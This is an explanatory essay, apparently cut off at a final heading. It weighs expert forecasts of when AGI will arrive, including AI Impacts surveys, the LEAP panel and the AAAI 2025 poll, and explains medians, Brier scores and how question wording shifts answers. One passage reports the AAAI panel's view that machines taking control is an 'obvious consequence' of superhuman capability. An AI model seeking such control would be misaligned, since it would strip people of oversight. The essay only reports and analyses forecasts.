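# How much weight to give academic and industry experts on when AGI will arrive

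## What the experts disagree about and what it means to weigh them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it. Academic researchers, company executives and trained forecasters have all published estimates of when it will arrive, ranging from "already here" to some time in the next century. A ministry planning its budget or a student picking a degree has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.

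The best-known figures come from a few sources. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) gives the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023. They forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, asked researchers a rather different question for a 2025 report. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for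 AGI. Company leaders mostly give interviews, and Kanchwala (2026) reported a recent one with the head of Google DeepMind in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

| Who | When | Thing forecast | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Respondents to the AAAI's poll | Published 2025 | Whether scaling up current methods will produce AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
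| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agrees it exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |

Hassabis's date and the middle LEAP expert's are about twenty years apart, and the AAAI figure is not a date. The conference authors answered three years before Hassabis did, which is a long time in this field. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally believes that his company has already reached AGI, according to Fried's (2026) report from a September briefing, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

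### AGI, HLMI and the full automation of labor

Brockman was at least candid about how vague the term is. In the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A forecast about something that vague can't be proven wrong, so people who run surveys need a firmer definition, and each has written a different one.

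Alongside HLMI, AI Impacts asks about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but for FAOL they reached 10% only in 2037 and 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. This is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers two guesses as to why: respondents may imagine that a few jobs, such as priest, will stay human whatever machines can do, or they may not have thought very hard. Journalists can therefore cite the same survey for the claim that AI researchers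 expect human-level machines in 2047 or for the claim that they expect them in 2116.

AI Impacts defines both terms by what machines could do, and neither definition mentions adoption, so the gap can't be explained by saying that FAOL also requires businesses to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, nevertheless describes FAOL as requiring adoption.

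LEAP's definition of AGI is narrower in scope. The system must be on sale and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, with performance in 2025 as the benchmark. A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, under which the system must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than whether it exists.

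Suppose that in 2029 an AI system does desk work better than nine in ten professionals in every field, but costs three times their wage, and no robot can yet plumb a house. This system would meet LEAP's criteria. It would not count as HLMI or FAOL, because both include physical work such as plumbing and require machines to be cheaper than human workers. It would also fall short of the definition used on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours criticizes that definition as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight.

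Even the same label can mean different things. In the early 2010s, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent researchers a questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), that also asked about "high-level machine intelligence". There the term meant a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much less than every task. Other forecasters set aside general ability and pick the milestone they think matters most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if it could keep the best humans in the world. That could happen years before HLMI, or only months before if automated research moves quickly.

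Only some of the disagreement is about words. LEAP's target is easier than HLMI in both scope and cost, yet LEAP's experts, answering two and a half years after the conference authors, still gave a later year. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines.

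### Medians, and the word "if"

A probability distribution describes a forecaster's beliefs more fully than a single year does. It gives, for every year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. That chance never falls from one year to the next, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive. The median is the year in which the chance passes 50%. To estimate the distribution, survey designers ask either how likely AGI is by a given year or by what year it will reach a given probability.

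On this reading, the conference authors gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, rather than predicting that it would arrive in 2047.

"Median" can also refer to the middle person in a group. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses. Each expert named the year that split their own probability in half, and 2050 is the middle one of those years. A wide spread in such a group can mean that all the experts are unsure, or that each is confident in a different answer.

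LEAP's date also carries a condition, and readers drop it easily. The institute first asked for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100. Then it asked when, supposing that it did. The middle expert answered 80% to the first question and, to the second, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain probability of AGI by a given year, multiply the two:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
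- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional 50% mark therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 2057. This estimate is rough, because multiplying the medians of two answers does not give exactly the median of everyone's products, but it is closer to what the panel said than "50% by 2050". The institute's own heading could mislead readers because it gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition. The panel's forecast is three years later than the conference authors' 2047 if the condition is ignored, and about ten years later if it is counted.

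The conference authors assumed that science continues without disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who expects a war over chip factories, or a treaty to pause AI development, should move those dates later before using them. Hassabis gave no probability with his "two to three years", so a listener can't tell whether it is his median or the outcome he thinks most likely.

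### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about eight times in ten. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

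Suppose three people forecast the same five AI milestones, and four of the five arrive on time. Ana gave every milestone 80%, so her Brier score, where lower is better, is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Ben gave every milestone 95% and scores (4 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 5 = 0.18. His overconfidence raised his score more on the one miss than it lowered it on the four hits. Carla gave 95% to the four that arrived and 20% to the one that did not, for a score of 0.01. Ana was perfectly calibrated, but unlike Carla, she had no idea which milestone would fail. A good forecaster needs both abilities, and the Brier score measures both.

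For AGI itself, none of this is available yet. AGI will arrive at most once, and by the time anyone can score the forecasts, they will be of no use. Even then, one outcome would be little evidence of calibration, since a person who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance might have been right to do so even if it arrived. Researchers can score forecasts of nearer events. LEAP's panellists, for example, forecast how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, which can be checked within months. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Such forecasts are also an uncertain guide to skill at forecasting AGI, because a person can be excellent at questions about the next six months and poor at questions about the next thirty years.

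### What "weight" can mean

"How much weight should the conference survey get?" looks like one question, but people who argue over it are often answering different ones.

They may be asking whether the sample represents the group. The 2023 survey is decent evidence of what conference authors thought in October 2023. It was large, and when Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias in who took part, most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy as "carefully chosen", so the panel's median doesn't represent any profession. Hassabis is one person, so his view doesn't represent a group either.

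Or they may be asking whether the group knows what it is talking about. If its members are badly informed, even a flawless poll will only record their bad information accurately. Conversely, Hassabis speaks only for himself, but he sees systems that the public has not seen. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but it also calls them too optimistic and notes that they have funds to raise. These points concern accuracy and incentives, so surveying more chief executives would not address them.

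The least discussed question is how much a source adds to what a reader has already learned from others. LEAP's experts said 80% and 2050, and its superforecasters said 80% and 2047. If the superforecasters used separate evidence, the match should make a reader more confident in both forecasts. If they had read the expert surveys and stayed close to them, their forecast mostly repeats the experts'. Sarma and colleagues find it encouraging that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they call these methods independent. That seems to overstate their independence, since the people behind all of them watched the same chatbots come out and read many of the same papers. A mediocre source with its own evidence can add more than an accurate one that repeats what the reader already knows, so no source has a fixed weight.

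### Who counts as an expert

Two groups of people are called experts on when AGI will arrive. The first group knows about AI. It includes conference authors, members of academic societies, leaders and staff of AI companies, and the economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel, who may never have trained a model. The second group has a measured record of good forecasts, mostly about politics and world events, but may know little about AI.

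Even the people who build AI differ in their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than those at frontier companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how wide that split is across the field, but they are reason enough to ask which researchers a headline about "AI researchers" refers to.

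80,000 Hours makes a good case that forecasting AI takes different skills from doing AI research, which is a reason not to simply trust the people who build the technology. A researcher can spend a whole career on one family of algorithms, but the arrival date of AGI depends on the whole field, as well as on investment and the supply of chips. Researchers also learn within days or weeks whether an idea works in an experiment, but they hardly ever get feedback on the probabilities they give in surveys, and people rarely get good at something without seeing their results.

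Forecasters also disagree with each other. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition, though some of their forecasts about the growth of computing power in AI training have already proved wrong. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and much more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Both groups are very good at forecasting, yet they gave similar odds for dates eighteen years apart. Samotsvety's knowledge of AI may explain the difference, but so may the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts. It may also be a selection effect, since people who choose to spend their time on AI tend to think already that it is a big deal. The two forecasts alone don't show how much each of these mattered.

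## Surveys of conference authors and how wording changes their answers

Research teams have surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI at least six times since 2012. Four of those surveys make up AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates. The researchers' dates for HLMI hardly moved for years and then jumped. Changing the question's wording also shifts the dates by decades, an effect known mainly because AI Impacts tested for it.

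### Six surveys, 2012 to 2024

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. Each respondent gave the years by which "high-level machine intelligence", in Müller and Bostrom's easier sense of the term, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median year for 50% was 2040. It was also 2040 among attendees of the AGI conferences, who presumably took AGI seriously, and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

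ESPAI began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their definition of HLMI required machines to do every task, rather than most professions, and the respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061. A smaller group answered the question about occupations instead, and their 50% date for FAOL was 2138. The median answers behind that date were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, round numbers that look more like impressions than calculations.

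*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of 524 authors at the same two conferences. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do all, or almost all, of the tasks that people can do now. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, and researchers contacted for the first time held much the same views as the 2016 respondents.

The second ESPAI, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents and again put HLMI at 2060. The first report on it, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), gave the date as 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. But six of those eight years were just the time between the surveys. The forecast date for HLMI had moved two years earlier, or one year after AI Impacts corrected its code, while the FAOL date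 had moved later, to 2164. The surveys therefore give no clear sign that researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2022.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the fourteen months between the previous survey and the October 2023 survey. Over that period, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier.

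| Survey | Respondents | Human-level AI, 10% | Human-level AI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, four groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | not asked | not asked |
| 2016, ESPAI | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2019, conference authors | 524 | – | 2060 | – | – |
| 2022, ESPAI | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023, ESPAI | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this did not cause the jump. Sandkühler and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with those from the added venues and found that their HLMI dates differed by about three months. Their FAOL dates differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year shift. The jump was also too large to be due to chance.

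Other answers in the 2023 survey make the jump look less dramatic. Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks from the 2022 survey, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the reason is that a task expected in eight years can't move thirteen years closer. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, so that date hasn't moved earlier either.

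AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Given the title, the dates have presumably moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL. The 2047 estimate comes from the previous survey, so it is not the latest from conference authors.

### How thousands of answers become one date

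The year 2047 is calculated from the survey responses and need not match any one person's answer. Each respondent who got the HLMI question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Before the calculation, AI Impacts threw out 555 answers across all the 2023 milestones because the probability fell over time, which is impossible, and it counted "never" as 100 million years.

Next it fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, including years beyond those points. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from zero towards 100% and are defined by a shape and a scale. For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers among people who got the question in that form. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers well,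 reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

Finally, AI Impacts averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The headline date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, such as 2047. Averaging the years directly wouldn't give a useful answer, because a few people say "never" or name a date in the far future. The average answer to "how many years until a 50% chance of FAOL?" is about 784,000 years.

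Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but it has a side effect, which a group of three imaginary researchers is enough to show. These are their chances of HLMI by each year:

| By | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 8% | 51% | 20% | 8% |
| 2040 | 5% | 30% | 85% | 40% | 30% |
| 2060 | 11% | 70% | 99% | 60% | 70% |
| 2080 | 15% | 90% | 99% | 68% | 90% |

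The mean and the median both pass 50% in about 2050, so the headline date is about the same either way. But the mean reaches 20% in 2030, five years before the median, because C is so confident of early arrival. By 2080 the median has reached 90%, while A's doubts keep the mean at 68%. A combined forecast that uses the mean therefore looks more uncertain than one that uses the median, with higher chances of both very early and very late arrival.

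### What the reanalysis changed

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. AI Impacts itself published the reanalysis and plans to use the new code for later surveys. One of his complaints is that the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, can pass through two of a person's three points but usually misses the third, and misses badly on more than 15% of the answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski is right about this, but replacing the gamma with curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast.

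Two other changes mattered much more. He took the median of the probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, weighting them equally.

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

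His rerun of the original method puts the FAOL date at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a large minority of respondents think FAOL will take centuries or never happen, and the mean can't get that high until many of their curves have risen too.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the 2073 median improves on 2047 as "very low", and his confidence in merging the two questions as "moderate". The objections to merging are that nobody answered the merged question, and that a compromise between two inconsistent answers may be no closer to the truth. He replies that the original method already merges answers to two forms of the question, one about years and one about probabilities, even though those answers also disagree. Someone who objects to merging on principle would have to publish four separate forecasts. He also worries, with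 some reason, that two headline numbers let people choose the one they like.

Of his changes, he is most confident in showing how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph. In the merged data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of answers is near zero and another is near 100%, so an average around the middle matches almost no one's answer.

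The respondents don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive differed from a typical colleague's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

### Tasks against occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to either the HLMI question or the FAOL question. With 1,714 usable answers to the first and 774 to the second in 2023, the two groups should differ only in the question they read. Their 50% dates were still 69 years apart. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't specific to one survey.

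The experiment proves that the difference between the two questions caused the gap. It can't show which difference, because there are several. Sandkühler and colleagues say that they don't know the cause, and they list candidates:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who got the FAOL question had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go.
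- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have dated the adoption of the machines, although both questions told them to think about feasibility.

The missing assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself, because respondents would have to expect wars or bans that delay AI for most of a century. The order of the questions is a better explanation. Someone who has just named the job they think will be hardest to automate, and estimated when that will happen, must put FAOL at least that late. The HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of the hardest task.

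Question order can't be the only cause, though, because the gap appears before respondents reach the FAOL question. They dated the automation of surgeons later than HLMI, and the automation of AI researchers later still. Taken literally, those answers mean that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people some years before they can do a surgeon's job. The word "occupation" seems to make people think of things a list of tasks leaves out, such as responsibility or knowing which task to do next.

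When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Priests, which 80,000 Hours had suggested, were not the main answer, and many respondents named work much like their own.

AI Impacts also made a rough third estimate that avoids both words. It asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level ability since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years of the HLMI forecast than to the 93 of the FAOL forecast. This favours the earlier date a little. Most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace should if anything give dates that are too late. But a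 typical area reaching human level requires much less than every task doing so, and Sandkühler and colleagues warn that the two have no clear relationship.

To separate the causes, AI Impacts could ask some people about tasks only after they had given dates for the four occupations, and others about occupations with no warm-up questions. Until someone runs this experiment, we won't know which of the two questions researchers understood as intended.

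### Years against probabilities

The second experiment changed even less, keeping the definition of HLMI the same and varying only how the question was framed. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone (the fixed-probabilities wording), and asked the other half how likely it was within a set number of years (the fixed-years wording). Forecasts from the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, or 2040, while those from the fixed-years group reached it in 34, or 2057. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

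Together, the two experiments split the respondents into four groups. Adamczewski gives the median answers in each group before any curve-fitting:

| Wording | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10 years, 20 years, and 40 (HLMI) or 50 (FAOL) years | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

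Four groups, randomly assigned from the same pool of conference authors, gave answers that bear on the chance that machines will be able to do everything by 2043, twenty years after the survey. One group said 50%, another said 30%, and a third said 2%. The fourth thought even a 10% chance was forty years away, so its figure for 2043 must be below 10%.

Wording also changes answers about ordinary jobs. The median respondent given the fixed-years wording put a 50% chance on retail salespeople being fully automated by 2043. Only about 15% of those given the fixed-probabilities wording chose a year later than 2043 for a 50% chance.

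Respondents given the fixed-years wording were asked about FAOL no more than 50 years ahead, where their median answer was still only 10%, so any 50% date for this group must come from a fitted curve. A gamma curve through their three median answers reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. With the other wording, the median answer for 50% was 70 years, or 2093. The published date of 2116 combines the two groups, so it rests partly on extrapolation far beyond the 50 years that half of the respondents were asked about.

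Sandkühler and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. That is reasonable, but it affects the headline date. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI would have been 2040 with fixed probabilities alone and 2057 with fixed years alone. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so some of the apparent shift from 2040 in their survey to 2061 in the first ESPAI comes from the form of the question, in addition to the effect of the harder milestone. LEAP's experts also named years for fixed probabilities, so the fairest comparison for their 2050 is the conference authors' 2040 from the 2023 survey, although the definitions still differ.

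It is unclear why such a small change has such a large effect, but a likely reason is that most respondents had no settled forecast to report. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and the survey took about 15 minutes. People who make up a forecast on the spot will rely on cues in the question. Respondents given a list of 10, 20 and 40 years can infer that 40 years is a long time and that 10 may well be too soon, but an empty box for the number of years gives them no such cue.

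### What the gap does to a single date

The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart. If the two are really the same event, at least one of the dates will be off by 34.5 years or more, whenever the event happens. A median can miss by that much without being a bad forecast, since half of the probability lies after it. But readers can't tell from the survey in advance which date will be further off.

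Surveying more researchers doesn't remove the effect of wording. Averaging many guesses cancels out independent errors, but wording pushes a whole group's answers in the same direction. Asking 20,000 researchers instead of 2,000 would give a more precise average for each version of the question, but the averages would still differ. Sandkühler and colleagues accept most of this. They count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and they cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how researchers asked.

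Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading, that the experts' answers may reflect a lack of stable opinions more than disagreement with each other, which would leave a survey nothing definite to measure. He still thinks the merged figure is useful. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Someone who puts FAOL at 0% within ten years surely disagrees with someone who puts it at 60%, whatever the wording, and people with no views at all probably wouldn't have moved their dates so far after ChatGPT.

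In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the survey's critics. She writes that AI Impacts deliberately varies the wording of its questions and, because it found that wording affects the answers, keeps every version in later surveys and reports the difference. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on some guess about the future. The guesses of many well-informed people, she argues, are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

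The argument about guessing is a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't show how much weight their answers should get against anyone else's. The point about keeping every version is stronger than it looks, because if each wording has its own roughly constant bias, changes between surveys can be trustworthy even when the dates are not. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier. In 2023, even respondents given the fixed-years wording, which produces later dates, forecast an earlier HLMI than the two wordings combined had in 2022. That is good evidence that researchers changed their minds. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier and the FAOL date much later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so its movement over those years is weak evidence.

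People who quote the survey show little of this caution. Grace admitted in 2022 that her headline figure "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. Of 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits the survey's public reputation. Many people have heard that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", but few know that the same researchers gave 2116 for FAOL. Anyone who uses the survey should at least give both dates.

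### Academics and industry researchers

ESPAI surveys researchers from both companies and universities, since both publish at the same conferences, so its data could show whether people in industry expect AGI sooner. Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two groups, but their published figures cover what HLMI would bring, not when it would arrive. The groups' answers about outcomes were similar. The median industry researcher gave an extremely good outcome a 12.75% chance, and the median academic gave it 10%. Both groups had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and also 5% when asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

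There is only weak evidence on whether researchers in industry and academia expect HLMI at different dates. The team looked up public information on a random sample of 369 respondents, including whether they worked in industry or academia, and compared it with their beliefs about HLMI. Most characteristics had no statistically significant link to those beliefs, and employer is not among the exceptions the paper names. But a sample this small could easily miss a difference of several years. The clearest difference in dates the team reports, 11 years between people who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else, comes from a comparison of about 1,600 people.

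Even a full breakdown by employer would only partly answer the question, because "industry" covers anyone who publishes from a company. A researcher who improves recommendations for an online shop has no more access to unreleased frontier models than a professor does. Industry authors also took part less often than academics, so if the two groups' dates differ, the published HLMI figure is skewed towards the academics' dates.

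## Polls by academic societies and university groups

Most of the AI researchers who answer polls by academic societies and university groups are academics. Few of these polls ask when AGI will arrive, but people still cite them in arguments about timelines. The AAAI has polled its members about advanced AI twice, in 2016 and for its 2025 report. University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024, a larger sample than in any AI Impacts survey.

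### The 76% who doubt scaling

In the summer of 2024, the AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, recruited 24 experienced researchers to describe where AI research was heading. Their report, AAAI (2025), came out the following March, with a chapter on each of 17 topics, including AGI. Most of the researchers were professors. A few worked for companies such as Microsoft and Sony, but none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. However, Peter Norvig of Google contributed to the AGI chapter, as did Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of deep learning.

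For the same report, the society surveyed its wider community and got 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Scaling usually means training the same kind of model with more data and computing power.

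The 76% is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Some 55% chose reasoning, but only 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% amounts to between 110 and 200 people. Letting respondents choose their topics may also have biased the result, and the chapter on embodied AI includes a caution about this kind of bias.

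A larger problem for timelines is that the question is about a method and doesn't mention a year. Suppose three respondents all think scaling has a 15% chance of producing AGI, and that if it works it will have done so by 2040. All three would tick "unlikely", but their timelines would still differ if they disagreed about how soon someone will find another way.

| Respondent | Scaling produces AGI by 2040 | If it doesn't, another method does by 2040 | AGI by 2040 |
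|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| Emil | 15% | 40% | 49% |
| Farah | 15% | 80% | 83% |

Conversely, someone might be sure that scaling will work but think the chips and power stations will take thirty years to build.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and panel member, has doubts about scaling but takes AGI very seriously. He called the huge investment in scaling misplaced, according to TechSpot. He also co-chaired the panel's chapter on ethics and safety, which describes machines taking control as the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than humans. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% of community respondents wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. Respondents could hold both views whether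 they expected AGI in 2030 or 2090, so these answers don't settle the date either.

The 76% does bear on dates, though, and is most useful for deciding how far to trust forecasts that extrapolate from computing power. If scaling is enough, a forecaster can estimate the year by extending the trends in spending and computing power, but otherwise the date depends on discoveries whose timing nobody knows how to predict. Suppose such a forecast gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, and the forecaster thinks the chance is only 15% if new ideas are needed. With 70% trust in the extrapolation, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 47%. If she cuts that trust to 40% because of the poll, which would be a big concession, the chance falls to 33%. She has to judge the size of the cut herself, because 76% of people answering "unlikely" is different from a 76% chance that scaling fails.

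### What "current approaches" meant in early 2025

The AAAI's study ran from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, just as the first reasoning models appeared. These language models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. As of late 2026, the leading systems reason in this way, use software tools and work for long stretches as agents. Whether the 76% were talking about systems like these depends on what they took "current approaches" to include.

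There is a decent case that the main ingredients of the 2026 systems already existed when the AAAI's panel wrote its report. The report discusses large reasoning models and cites the January 2025 paper on DeepSeek's R1. It also describes an "explosion" of startups hoping to sell agents built on language models, and covers models that use calculators and formal reasoning systems. The panel still saw basic gaps. According to The Decoder, it listed weaknesses in long-term planning, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a human-like memory for events.

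But many respondents may well have read the question more narrowly in 2025. TechSpot, for example, paraphrased it as asking about adding computing power and data to current models. On that reading, training a model by having it practise on problems with checkable answers is already a partly new approach, and the poll provides little evidence about it. The wording also means that if AGI arrives, sceptics and enthusiasts could still disagree about whether the system that achieved it was a new approach or a product of scaling.

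Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary prose. Contest mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but symbolic methods ought to have been most needed there, so this is evidence against the majority view. Those respondents could reply that models now write and run their own programs, and that this counts as symbolic. It is hard to say how anyone would measure the share of techniques that are symbolic.

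The survey came closer to asking about timing in its questions on factuality (not stating falsehoods) and trustworthiness. About 60% of respondents disagreed that either would soon be solved, though the survey did not define "soon".

### The Fellows' poll of 2016

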